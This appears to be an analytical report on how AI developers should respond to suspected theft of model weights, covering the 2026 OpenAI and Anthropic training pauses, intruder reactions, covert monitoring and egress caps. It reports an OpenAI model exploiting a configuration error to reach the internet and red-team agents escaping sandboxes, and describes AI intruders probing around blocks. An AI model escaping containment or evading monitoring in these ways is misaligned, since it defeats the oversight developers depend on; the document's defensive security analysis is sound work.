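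OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL training and internal use of the models resumed on October 1. During the pause, staff had teams of AI agents attack the research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found before it resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company barred internet access.

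Those 11 days were shorter than the summer disruption, perhaps because OpenAI had already rebuilt some of its defences. They may be a poor guide to how long a theft would take to contain. OpenAI knew which model had reached the internet and how, whereas a team facing a foreign intelligence service may not know how long the intruder has been inside. But removing a thief who used a single stolen account could take less than 11 days.

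Anthropic halted less of its training that summer, after discovering its models' break-ins. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused higher-risk RL environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks) for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but developers still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

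Anthropic's later delay has more to do with weight theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. He says the main reasons were to better protect its weights and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions, and that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to security, safeguards and alignment.

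A developer that waits before starting a run loses no work, has nothing to restart or roll back, and can plan other uses for the GPUs. The delay is therefore evidence of how much time Anthropic would give up for better weight security, but not of what it costs to halt a run already in progress.

### What the pauses cost

Neither company has published the cost of its pauses. OpenAI says only that the stricter standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini reports that outside experts estimate OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the intrusion, which would pay for 16 to 60 hours on the example cluster. The estimate does not include the cost of idle or delayed training.

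At the example's prices, halting the whole cluster for 11 days would cost $66 million. OpenAI's actual cost could be much higher or lower, because the company hasn't said how many GPUs the September pause affected or what other work those GPUs did in the meantime.

The safeguards that follow a halt can cost more than the halt itself. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the share varies widely between workloads. If half of the example cluster's GPUs generate attempts for RL training, monitoring them at that rate would take the equivalent of 10,000 GPUs, or $600,000 a day. After 140 days, the total would match the cost of a 14-day halt. A developer would need much of this monitoring even without an intrusion, so only part of that total is a cost of the halt.

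Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic lost any computing time by delaying pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed in October, said that the company had postponed pretraining "for more than a month" to harden its defences against weight theft. *Same Song, New Ticker* counts this as some evidence for the delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

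Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but this is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little. As Tech Trenches notes, the stock was joining major indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, and the prospectus had already disclosed the delay.

### Losing the lead by waiting, or by theft

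Developers worry about delay mainly because their rivals keep training. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a developer leads its nearest rival by three months, a 14-day halt uses up about 15% of that lead and a six-week delay nearly half.

When models are improving faster, each day of delay forgoes more improvement. According to WPXI, the evaluation group METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a two-week halt forgoes about as much improvement as a four-week halt would have a year earlier.

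Anthropic also kept a finished model, Mythos, from general release from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes a broader claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or commercial lead for its mission, and replies that it sometimes makes a sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Amodei has an interest in presenting such decisions as sacrifices, but his account fits the fact that a model earns less while its developer withholds it.

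Competition can also make a developer reluctant to promise a halt in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training of models it could not adequately control. Anthropic argued that the world may end up less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the field needs shared safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

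The argument that a unilateral pause gives up a developer's lead is weaker when the developer suspects theft, because continuing the run may also lose the lead. A Chinese developer that is 6 to 12 months behind could close most of that gap by obtaining a late checkpoint. Halting the run delays training by days or weeks, whereas a successful theft could give a rival months of progress at once.

Theft may also become more attractive as other ways of catching up are closed off. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that American developers have made distillation harder for Chinese companies, and that this strengthens the case for protecting the weights. He offers no data, but his reasoning is sound.

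The losses from a halt and from a theft are not directly comparable. A halt is certain to lose the developer time against every competitor that keeps training. A theft helps only those who obtain the weights, and they don't get the staff and methods that produced them, so the developer can rebuild some of its lead with the next model. A spy agency might also keep the weights to itself, in which case the harm would come more from misuse than from competition.

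Halting the training run protects the developer's lead only if it prevents harm that closing the checkpoint storage and cutting the connections would not. The developer should weigh the losses from a halt against only that extra protection.

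## Whether visible action alerts the intruder

Halting the job or cutting the cluster's connections may show the intruder that someone has noticed the theft. The intruder can then react before the team has found and closed every way in. Security agencies warn about this risk, but at least one experienced incident response firm thinks it is overstated. Their evidence comes mostly from thefts of much smaller files, such as emails, so not all of it applies to a thief who has to move hundreds of gigabytes.

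### What a warned intruder may do

| Reaction | Effect on a theft of weights | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the copying | A slow transfer could finish within minutes | An egress cap that is already in place |
| Destroy logs or data | The team cannot tell what left, or loses the run itself | Logs on a separate system; read-only checkpoints |
| Switch to another backdoor | Copying resumes by another route | Measuring all outgoing traffic |
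| Change methods | Alarms no longer recognise the intruder's tools | Measuring all outgoing traffic |
| Go quiet and return | The thief comes back for a better checkpoint | Close monitoring until the run ends |

When the target is a large file, the intruder's most dangerous reaction is to speed up the transfer. Suppose a thief is sending the sixteenfold-compressed copy of the example model, 250 GB, at 10 Mbit/s to avoid notice. After one day 108 GB has left, and the rest would take another 32 hours. If the thief notices a response and switches to 1 Gbit/s, the rest takes 19 minutes. A visible measure that leaves a fast route open could therefore cause the loss the team is trying to prevent. This danger is inferred from arithmetic, since no published case shows an intruder rushing a transfer of this size after a warning.

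The intruder is less likely to destroy data, because a spy usually gains nothing from it. If the intruder deletes checkpoints while the job is running, the job can save a new one from GPU memory. But if the team has already killed the job and the intruder then deletes every stored checkpoint, the run is lost, along with up to $540 million of computing in the earlier example.

If the thief deleted logs, the team would be unable to work out which checkpoint was copied, or how much of it. Some intruders delete logs routinely. CISA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), a joint advisory with the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners, describes intruders who clear logs, switch logging off and reverse their own changes to settings. After a separate breach at a federal agency, CISA advised organisations to collect their logs in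 one place, separate from the systems being logged.

New backdoors and tools help someone stealing weights less than someone stealing emails. A few emails can leave through a new route before anyone finds it, but hundreds of gigabytes of weights still have to pass through the site's connections. A team that measures the whole site's traffic can notice a transfer that large whichever tool the thief uses, even if the thief hides separate channels among the traffic of busy machines such as proxies, as the intruders in the 2025 advisory did.

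An intruder who goes quiet stops sending data, which gives the team time. The pause does harm if the team assumes containment has worked and the intruder returns near the end of the run.

### The dispute over tipping off

In its 2021 playbook, CISA warns that some adversaries watch the defenders' response and change their methods to escape it. To avoid "tipping off" the intruder, it advises defenders to learn as much as possible about the intruder's abilities and likely reactions. CISA acknowledges that defenders must then weigh the risk of letting the intruder stay until they know the full scope of the intrusion.

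The 2025 advisory warns that partial action may alert the intruders and prevent a full eviction, and that defenders may need to find the full extent of the access before removing it all at once. A response on one network may also lead the intruders to hide their access on others. This could affect a developer that rents its cluster, because the same group may also be in the networks of its cloud provider or a contractor.

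CrowdStrike gives similar advice about intruders who want long-term access and whose reach is unclear. Blocking them piece by piece leads to a long game of "whack-a-mole", so the team should find all their ways back in and close them at the same time. For attacks that are obviously destructive, the company recommends containing them immediately.

*The Forgotten Factor*, a 2023 white paper by the Finnish security company WithSecure, argues that intruders seldom react in the ways defenders fear. The company's response team had seen intruders go dormant in only a few cases, less than 1% of its engagements. It also found fewer than a handful of cases in which an intruder quickly changed all its methods during a single break-in. WithSecure considers good live monitoring enough to handle most of these reactions, because defenders can see what the intruder tries next.

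The 1% figure is weak evidence about the intruders most likely to steal weights. All the dormant intruders were politically motivated, for example state-backed groups, while WithSecure says most attacks come from criminals who want money quickly. It does not give the share of its own engagements that involved states. If the share was one in 50, nearly half of the state-backed intruders could have gone dormant and the total would still be under 1%. If it was one in five, fewer than 5% of them did.

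The figure may also be too low, because an intruder who goes quiet and stays hidden looks the same as one the team has removed. The figure covers only dormancy, not the other reactions. WithSecure sells monitoring, so it has an interest in presenting monitoring as the solution. Some of the dormant intruders in its data went quiet after responders installed detection software, which suggests that monitoring can alert an intruder to the response.

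The two sides disagree less than it seems. WithSecure recommends immediate containment when an intruder is about to take data, even if some access may remain. It accepts that a few more days of preparation may do no further harm when a state-backed intruder has been inside for more than three months and is idle. CISA's playbook also includes short-term measures to isolate the intruder. If someone is copying weights, neither position supports leaving a fast route for transferring data open while the team completes its investigation.

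WithSecure estimates that an experienced team with good visibility can remove an intruder in a planned operation within 72 hours of detection. In that time, a thief sending at 8 Mbit/s could move the whole sixteenfold-compressed copy. The team can wait that long only if it can keep unexplained traffic well below that rate.

### How state-backed intruders have reacted

The best-documented reaction by an intruder followed a fix by Barracuda, whose email security gateways scan customers' incoming mail. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes Mandiant's investigation. A group that Mandiant calls UNC4841, and believes to be spying for China, had been using a previously unknown flaw in the gateways since October 2022.

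| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 19 | Barracuda discovers the intrusions |
| May 20 and 21 | Barracuda fixes the flaw and begins sending out patches to remove the intruders |
| May 21 to 22 | The group alters its malware to survive the patches |
| May 22 to 24 | The group works at high speed against victims in at least 16 countries |
| May 23 | Barracuda announces the flaw publicly |
| May 30 | Mandiant first sees a new backdoor, Depthcharge |
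| Early June | A second wave of activity begins, the most intense of the campaign |
| June 6 | Barracuda urges customers to replace compromised devices immediately |

The group changed its malware before the public announcement, so the patches themselves probably alerted it. The change took about a day, which is long enough for a thief with a 100 Mbit/s connection to send the example model compressed to a quarter of its size.

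Depthcharge could survive the replacement of a device, because customers often export the settings of an old gateway to the new one, and the backdoor travelled with the settings. The Record's *Chinese hackers accused of using Barracuda bug against federal, local US agencies* reports that the group installed the backdoor on about 2.5% of the compromised devices, all at targets it valued highly. A team rebuilding a training cluster should check any settings from compromised machines before copying them.

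Barracuda's response still achieved a good deal. Cybersecurity Dive reports that neither the company nor Mandiant saw anyone exploit the flaw again after the May 20 patch. But the group kept its access to some important targets, and a frontier developer would probably be one. Greater secrecy might not have helped Barracuda much, since TechTarget quotes Mandiant's conclusion that the group "anticipated and was prepared for remediation efforts". Barracuda also had to send its patches to devices that the intruders already controlled, whereas a developer can prepare most of its measures where an intruder can't see them.

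In November 2014, Russian intruders in the US State Department's unclassified network fought to keep their access when defenders tried to remove them. Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat* reproduces a Washington Post account of the 24-hour struggle. Whenever specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) cut the link between the malware and its control server, the intruders set up another. According to Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017), the NSA's deputy director, Richard Ledgett, said that hackers normally flee when discovered and that this was the first time they had not. He first dated the episode to late 2015, but Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) reports that the agency confirmed the date was wrong.

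*State Department shuts down email system after suspected hacker attack* (Dissent, 2014) relays an Associated Press report that the department shut down its entire unclassified email system for the first time. The defenders also had an advantage that a private developer could not expect. Schneier's *Incident Response as "Hand-to-Hand Combat"* quotes Ledgett as saying that the NSA could spy on the attackers' tools and tactics.

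Even so, the removal may not have lasted. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Breached White House Via US State Department* reports that the department seemed to have trouble getting rid of such intruders permanently. They had also used a hijacked State Department email account to break into an unclassified White House system. *State Department Shuts Down Unclassified Network to Upgrade Security* (Lemos, 2015) reports that the department shut down its unclassified network again in March 2015, this time in a planned outage to improve security.

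Axios' *Russia hacked State Dept in 2014 to test US response* (2017) describes the attack as a deliberate test of how far the United States would escalate. If so, the intruders may have wanted a fight, and the case is a poor guide to how a thief who mainly wants a file would react. Both cases also became known because the intruders reacted so strongly, while successful removals attract little attention when the intruders simply leave.

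More recent evidence on state-backed groups is less detailed. A CISA advisory (2025) draws on investigations in several countries through July 2025 into activity that overlaps with the group known as Salt Typhoon. In its case study, defenders stopped the intruders before they could move further through the network, but the case study focuses on the intruders' techniques rather than how they reacted.

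AI agents can react much faster than people, within 29 seconds in the Argentine case that Columbus reported. OpenAI's agents probed their surroundings most when they lacked the access they expected. An AI intruder may therefore look for a way around a block even if it doesn't know that people are responding, and hiding the reason for the block would not prevent this.

### What someone inside would notice

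The table ranks the main measures from least to most likely to alert the intruder. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has published a test of them on a training cluster.

| Measure | What the intruder would notice | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Study logs and traffic records on separate systems | Nothing, unless they have reached those systems | None needed |
| Stop the deletion of old checkpoints | More files in storage than usual | A change in storage policy |
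| Cap the egress rate | Nothing if they send slowly; a sudden slowdown if they send fast | A congested line |
| Halt the job | Idle GPUs and no new checkpoints | A hardware fault |
| Copy memory or install monitoring software | Unfamiliar programs on the machine | A software update |
| Deny all egress or isolate the site | Every outside connection fails | A network outage |
| Revoke one account or block one destination | Their own login or transfer fails while others work | A mistake by staff, at best |

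The intruder's remaining options matter as much as what they notice. Isolating the whole site will certainly alert the intruder, but it leaves them only the people and programs already inside. Blocking one address alerts them almost as much and leaves every other route open. A team that blocks a single address to test a weak suspicion should therefore first cap the total data leaving the site.

An intruder could plausibly mistake a deliberate stop for one of the faults that constantly interrupt large runs. At the rate Meta expects on 100,000 GPUs, a run would stop about 80 times a day, so one more stop would reveal nothing. But a job normally restarts within minutes, so an intruder who sees it still idle after several hours has some reason to worry.

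Suppose long halts happen for ordinary reasons once every 18 days, and the intruder believes there is a 1% chance each day that the team will discover the theft and halt the job. After seeing a long halt, the intruder should put the chance that discovery caused it at about 15%. Many thieves would carry on at those odds, but a cautious one might not.

An intruder with administrator rights can also look for the cause of the stoppage. If it was deliberate, they can find a command from someone's account and a disabled restart, rather than the error messages, broken machine and automatic restart attempts that follow a real fault. Disguising a halt as a fault therefore works best against a thief who can only read the checkpoint store and sees only a missing save, though a halt also hinders that thief least.

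Blocked egress is harder to disguise, though it is sometimes possible. If one destination stops responding, the intruder can check from outside that the server is working and try another destination. If that one works, the block is most likely deliberate. If every destination fails at once, an outage is plausible for a while, especially during maintenance that staff announced earlier. A bandwidth cap can look like congestion for longer. A halt to the training run can pass for a fault only if it is short or the intruder has a limited view of the system, and a network cut is more likely to pass for one if it affects everyone.

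### Keeping the response quiet

The Australian Signals Directorate's September 2026 manual tells organisations to use trusted systems, separate from the compromised one, to plan how to remove intruders. Intruders may already be reading staff email or chat. The 2025 advisory describes groups that compromise mail servers and administrators' devices to watch for signs of detection.

A response team therefore needs laptops, accounts and a chat service that do not depend on the company's normal logins. It should have these ready before an incident, because ordering 20 new accounts during one could also alert the intruder. CISA's playbook recommends telling the users of compromised machines by phone rather than email. It also warns against submitting the intruder's malware to public analysis services, where the intruder may see it.

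In a training cluster, an intruder can also learn of the response from the job scheduler, the ticketing system or the code repository where engineers prepare changes to firewall rules. AI assistants with access to internal messages could reveal it too, particularly if the suspected intruder is one of the company's own models. The team should keep its plans out of everything those assistants can read.

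Limiting who knows about the response also helps, but network and storage engineers have to carry out much of the work, and they will be slower if they hear of it at the last minute. The incident leader can tell them early that they need to be available for urgent maintenance, and explain the reason shortly before the work starts. The advisory also reminds defenders to follow the rules on reporting breaches, which limit how much they can keep secret.

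The team should prepare every action before taking any that the intruder could see. WithSecure recommends deciding how to perform each one, who will do it and how long it will take, so that the team can carry them all out within a short period. If the team closes the accounts and routes one after another over four hours, an intruder who notices the first step and still has a 1 Gbit/s route can send 1.8 TB, more than the whole fourfold-compressed copy. If the team closes them all within 20 minutes, the intruder can send at most 150 GB, less than even the sixteenfold-compressed copy.

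Coordinated actions do not all have to happen at the same moment. Under the Australian manual, organisations should coordinate and sequence their actions to give intruders fewer chances to get back in, while taking account of the risk to operations. Jermaine Roebuck, who oversees threat hunting at CISA, said that organisations struggle to identify the right steps and put them in the correct order. A rehearsal shows which steps depend on others, for example when revoking an account would also lock out the engineer who has to change the firewall.

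If people are operating the intrusion, acting outside their apparent working hours may help a little by delaying their reaction, but the team would need to have watched them long enough to know their habits. The Record notes that UNC4841's activity fell sharply from January 20 to 22, 2023, around the Chinese New Year. Timing makes no difference against automated tools or AI agents.

Secrecy matters less once the team has acted, but the intruder may still be waiting. The Australian manual calls for closer monitoring until there is enough evidence that the intruder has gone and has not regained access.

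### When the suspect may be a colleague

Discussing the plan on separate systems does not hide it from an insider who has an account on them. The suspect may be the storage engineer who would normally receive the alert. Automatic alerts make this worse because they can reach everyone on call before anyone has decided to keep the matter quiet. A developer can avoid this by sending alerts about checkpoint access to two people who cannot read the checkpoints, ideally in different departments.

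The Australian manual lists signs of a malicious insider, such as excessive copying, use of removable drives and unusual activity outside working hours, but it does not cover an insider on the response team. The incident leader should start with a few people whose access could not have produced the alert, and bring in an outside investigator if too few people qualify. One member of this group should check the others' logs. Leaving an engineer out of an incident they would normally handle may also warn them, so it is sometimes safer to give them a harmless part of the work and withhold the rest.

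WithSecure finds insiders harder to predict than spies or criminals. It generally advises containing them once the team knows the full scope of the incident, or sooner if they seem about to do exceptional damage. Leaving the building with the weights on a drive would count as exceptional damage. If the evidence points to one person, the team can check its plan with lawyers, then revoke that person's network and building access while a manager meets them in person. At the same time, the team should replace any shared passwords and keys the person knew, because they could still use those after their own account was closed.

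## Watching the intruder covertly to learn the extent of the breach

A team can let an intrusion continue for a time and watch it without alerting the intruder, in order to find every way in before closing any of them. This approach suits cases where the intruder has not yet reached the weights or can send data out only slowly. It is a poor choice while a fast copy is running. In the best-documented case, defenders removed the intruder they were watching but missed a second one, who later stole files on 21.5 million people.

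### What watching can reveal

CISA's 2021 playbook lists questions that investigators should answer, such as how the intruder got in, which accounts they hold and whether data has left. For a theft of weights, the main ones are these:

| What the team needs to find | How the intruder may reveal it | What can happen if the team misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | They use the same route again | They return by it after the eviction |
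| Backdoors | A hidden program contacts its operator | They reconnect within minutes |
| Accounts and keys | Staff accounts log in from unfamiliar machines | They log in as an employee |
| Staging machines, where they collect and compress the copy | Large files and heavy computing appear where no job is running | A private copy survives and the transfer resumes |
| Destination | Outgoing traffic goes to an unfamiliar address | Nobody asks the host to preserve or remove the stolen files |

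WithSecure warns that a single missed machine or credential may be enough to let the intruder back in. If an intruder has five ways back in and the team has a 90% chance of finding each, the team will find all five only 59% of the time. With ten ways back in, the team will find them all 35% of the time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly warns in its current guidance that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is monitoring (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*).

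Covert watching shows the team only what the intruder uses. A backdoor held in reserve may send nothing for months, and the team will find it only by examining the machine it is on. Watching also may not reveal the entry point if the intruder broke in two years ago and has used a stolen password ever since.

The team can learn much without letting the intrusion continue. Stored logs show past logins and transfers, and copies of disks and memory show which programs the intruder installed. The benefit of watching is limited to what the team could not have learned from these sources.

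WithSecure thinks that benefit has shrunk, because investigators can usually work out an intruder's aims from published research on known groups. This argument is more convincing for criminals who reuse common tools than for a state group attacking a training cluster, since no account of such an attack has been published.

### What the official guidance allows

None of the main official guides forbids watching, but all of them treat it as risky.

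| Guidance | Position on letting an intrusion continue | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2025 | Balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate further | Talk to the legal department before moving an attacker into a monitored sandbox |
| Australian Signals Directorate, 2026 | Allowed for a short period, in limited circumstances | Take legal advice and consult the system's owners |
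| CISA, 2021 | Weigh the risk of letting the intruder stay until the scope is known | Leave sandboxes to advanced security teams |

Nelson and colleagues say that intentional delay "can be dangerous" because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems. They are writing about sandboxes, where the attacker is supposed to be under control. Their point applies more strongly to an intruder on the real network.

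The Australian Signals Directorate accepts delaying an intruder's removal to understand the extent of the compromise and plan the removal, but not to collect general intelligence about the intruder. On a rented cluster, the owners to consult about the delay would include the cloud provider, whose other customers may also be at risk.

The guides don't define "short period". They are written for every kind of organisation, and a delay that is safe for an office network could be far too long for a cluster with a fast connection and a nearly finished model.

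### US law on monitoring one's own network

American law generally lets a company watch an intruder on its own systems. But the federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting the content of communications in transit, so a team that records an intruder's traffic has to rely on an exception.

| Exception | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the provider | A company may monitor a service it runs to protect its own rights and property | The monitoring must serve that protection, not just collect evidence for the police |
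| Consent | A company may monitor users who have agreed, for example through a login notice | An outsider who bypassed the notice may not have agreed, and some states require consent from everyone involved |
| Computer trespasser | People working with government investigators may intercept an intruder's communications if the owner authorises it | It excludes people with a contract to use the system, such as most employees, and covers only the trespasser's traffic |

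The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies a broader permission to monitor their own systems for security purposes. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only for short periods, so the developer's lawyers should check whether it is in force.

These permissions cover only the company's own systems. If the thief has moved the weights to a hacked server at another company, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars the team from breaking in to delete them. It has to ask the server's owner or the police.

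Disclosure rules limit how long a listed company can keep an incident secret. The company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors, and may not unreasonably delay that decision. The report can omit technical details that would hamper the response, and the Attorney General can approve a delay to protect national security or public safety. The theft of a frontier model would very probably be material. A suspected theft may not be, but it could become material while the team is watching the intruder.

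WithSecure goes further and says that law and regulation largely prevent organisations from delaying action to gather intelligence. It names no law, and the NIST and Australian guides assume that some delay can be legal. WithSecure's other point, that regulators and customers may react badly, is a better reason for caution. A developer that loses its weights while watching the thief will have to explain why it did not act sooner.

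### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) manages the federal workforce and in 2014 also held files from security clearance investigations. CBS News reports that in March of that year the Department of Homeland Security spotted data flowing out of OPM's network overnight, and that OPM then monitored the hacker for two months with help from the FBI, the NSA and others.

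KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a security news site, sets out the timeline from a 241-page congressional report. The report calls the two intruders X1 and X2.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 20, 2014 | The government's computer emergency team tells OPM that data is leaving its network |
| Following weeks | OPM watches X1 to gather counterintelligence |
| May 7 | X2 logs in with a contractor's credentials, installs malware and creates a backdoor |
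| May 27 | OPM evicts X1 in an operation it calls the "Big Bang" |
| July and August | X2 takes the background investigation files |
| December | The intruders take 4.2 million personnel records |
| March 26, 2015 | They begin taking fingerprint data |
| April 15, 2015 | OPM finds the first sign of X2 |

OPM watched X1 for up to 68 days, and X2 was also inside for the last 20 of them. OPM acted to remove X1 after seeing the intruder install keyloggers on several database administrators' computers. According to CBS News, it had planned the removal for a three-day weekend and reset administrative accounts as part of it. The removal apparently worked against X1, but X2 stayed inside unnoticed for another 323 days.

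The monitoring also had a drawback. The *Cyber Aware Case Study* from the ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, notes that during this period X1 took manuals that served as a roadmap to OPM's systems. The manuals may have helped X2. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concludes that the 2014 breaches were likely connected to, and possibly coordinated with, the breach found in 2015.

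Evicting X1 in March might not have prevented the larger theft, because X2 got in with a contractor's credentials, which the eviction would not necessarily have cancelled. According to the congressional report, as quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, X2 went undetected because of gaps in OPM's security. The report also found that requiring a second proof of identity at remote logins would have ended the intruder's access. An agency with better security might have been able to watch X1 and still catch X2.

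The report's judgements are partly political. Robinson (2016), in *The final word on the OPM breach*, notes that Republican staff wrote the report and that the committee's Democrats rejected at least some of it. But ODNI's account also says that the second intruder got in while OPM was watching the first.

The Australian manual lists what an organisation should consider before it decides that an intruder has gone:

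- whether investigators have identified the entry route and the full extent of the compromise;
- whether they have found and removed the backdoors and other unauthorised routes;
- whether they have rebuilt or verified the affected systems;
- whether they have dealt with compromised accounts, keys and links of trust between systems;
- whether a further search finds no sign of the intruder.

OPM was confident after the Big Bang, but it did not know the full extent of the compromise. A developer in the same position should search for a second intruder before evicting the first, and again afterwards.

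### RSA, 2011

RSA, a security company, sold login devices called SecurID. In early 2011 one of its analysts, Todd Leetham, tracked intruders through its network while they were still active. Greenberg (2021) writes in *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* that Leetham almost caught up with them after three or four days.

eWeek's *RSA SecurID* reports that the thieves who breached RSA moved files to a compromised server at a hosting provider and from there to another remote server. RSA could have blocked the first transfer at its own gateway, but not the second, which ran between machines it did not control. A team that lets a transfer continue so it can learn the destination may likewise find only a staging server, and the thief can forward the weights from there within minutes.

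On March 17, RSA's chairman told customers that the company had identified an attack "in progress", as eWeek's *RSA Warns SecurID Customers of Data Breach* reports. By then the intruders had taken information about SecurID. RSA did not know whether they also had the key to decrypt the stolen data, according to the podcast Malicious Life. A developer that encrypts its checkpoints would also need to find out whether an intruder had the keys, so its team should watch the system that holds them as closely as the checkpoint storage.

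These accounts do not show that RSA deliberately let the theft continue, so the case is weaker evidence about covert monitoring than the OPM breach. It does show that experienced defenders can pursue an intruder closely and still be too late to stop the theft.

### Conditions for watching

A team should watch the intruder only if it can see what they are doing almost as it happens. WithSecure says defenders should ideally be no more than 5 to 15 minutes behind an active intruder. That requires central records of the programs, connections and file changes on each machine, with people or software checking them continuously.

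WithSecure estimates a delay of four hours or more if investigators rely only on forensics, the examination of evidence copied from machines. Investigators have to find out who can reach the machine, send that person instructions and tools, wait for the evidence and then analyse it. This may take eight hours or longer on average.

The amount that can leave before the team knows about it is the delay multiplied by the egress rate:

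| Delay | Data sent at 1 Gbit/s | Data sent at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 38 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 15 minutes | 113 GB | 1.1 GB |
| 4 hours | 1.8 TB | 18 GB |
| 8 hours | 3.6 TB | 36 GB |

With a 15-minute delay and an open 1 Gbit/s line, a thief could send nearly half of the 250 GB copy of the example model before the team noticed. At 10 Mbit/s, the thief could send only 36 GB during an eight-hour delay.

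WithSecure's delay of 5 to 15 minutes, which comes from its own experience, may also be too long by now. Its 2023 paper cites an average of 84 minutes for an intruder to reach a second machine, but CrowdStrike's average for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes. Shortening the delay in proportion gives 2 to 5 minutes. An AI agent issuing 1,500 commands an hour could issue 375 in 15 minutes, so a team watching one needs software that can cut it off without waiting for a person.

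#### A hard limit on what can leave

The team needs a site-wide egress cap before it starts watching. It can then calculate how long it can afford to watch:

watching time = (data the team is willing to lose − data that may already have left) / egress cap

Suppose the team is willing to lose 125 GB, half of the smallest usable copy, and its records show that at most 60 GB has left so far. The remaining 65 GB would take six days to send at a cap of 1 Mbit/s, or 14 hours at 10 Mbit/s. If more than 125 GB may already have left, or the team cannot put a limit on the amount, it has no time to watch.

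The formula doesn't cover drives carried out of the building, or small secrets such as passwords and encryption keys, which an intruder can send out under even the tightest cap. The team has to decide separately whether it can accept those losses.

#### A time limit and written triggers

The calculated time is an upper limit, and the team should usually stop watching well before it. If the team has not yet found the full scope of the breach, WithSecure advises reviewing the decision within four hours and updating the removal plan. Once the team believes it has the full scope, WithSecure recommends acting as soon as possible.

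The team should also write down in advance which events will end the watch early. Without such a list, people who have spent days following an intruder may be tempted to wait for one more discovery. Suitable triggers for a training cluster include:

| Trigger | Why it should end the watch |
|---|---|
| An unexplained read of a real checkpoint | The theft may have begun |
| Control of the login system, the job scheduler or checkpoint storage | The intruder could bypass or undo containment |
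| Access to backups | They could destroy the run as well as copy it |
| Loss of logs from a watched machine | The team can no longer see what they are doing |
| Signs of a second intruder | The team's picture of the breach is wrong |
| Unexplained traffic above the agreed amount | The cap is failing or has a gap |
| The end of the time limit | The agreed risk has run out |

The first three follow WithSecure's advice to judge an intruder's progress by the credentials and data they can reach. The second intruder is on the list because of the OPM breach. If one appears, the team should protect the weights immediately, even if it isn't ready to evict anyone.

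One named person should have the authority to end the watch at any hour, and a deputy should have it when that person is asleep. WithSecure warns against leaving an active criminal group uncontained over a weekend, because such groups often act outside working hours. If the team lacks the staff to watch all night, it should contain the intruder before leaving for the day.

The team must have its containment measures ready before the watch begins, because time spent writing a firewall rule after a trigger would further delay containment.

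### Throttled routes, sandboxes and decoy checkpoints

The team can reduce the danger of watching by controlling what the intruder can reach. These methods fall between full containment and leaving the intruder alone.

A throttled route leaves the intruder's connection open but slows it down. The team can still see the destination and the commands that arrive, while copying all the weights would take weeks. CISA similarly advises responders to adjust their tools to slow the intruder's advance and make detection more likely. If the thief looks for a faster route, the team can learn from the attempt only by observing it.

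**A sandbox** is an imitation of the real environment. The team redirects the intruder into it and records what they do. CISA counts this as a form of containment because the intruder can't reach the real systems if the redirection works. However, it reserves the method for mature security teams.

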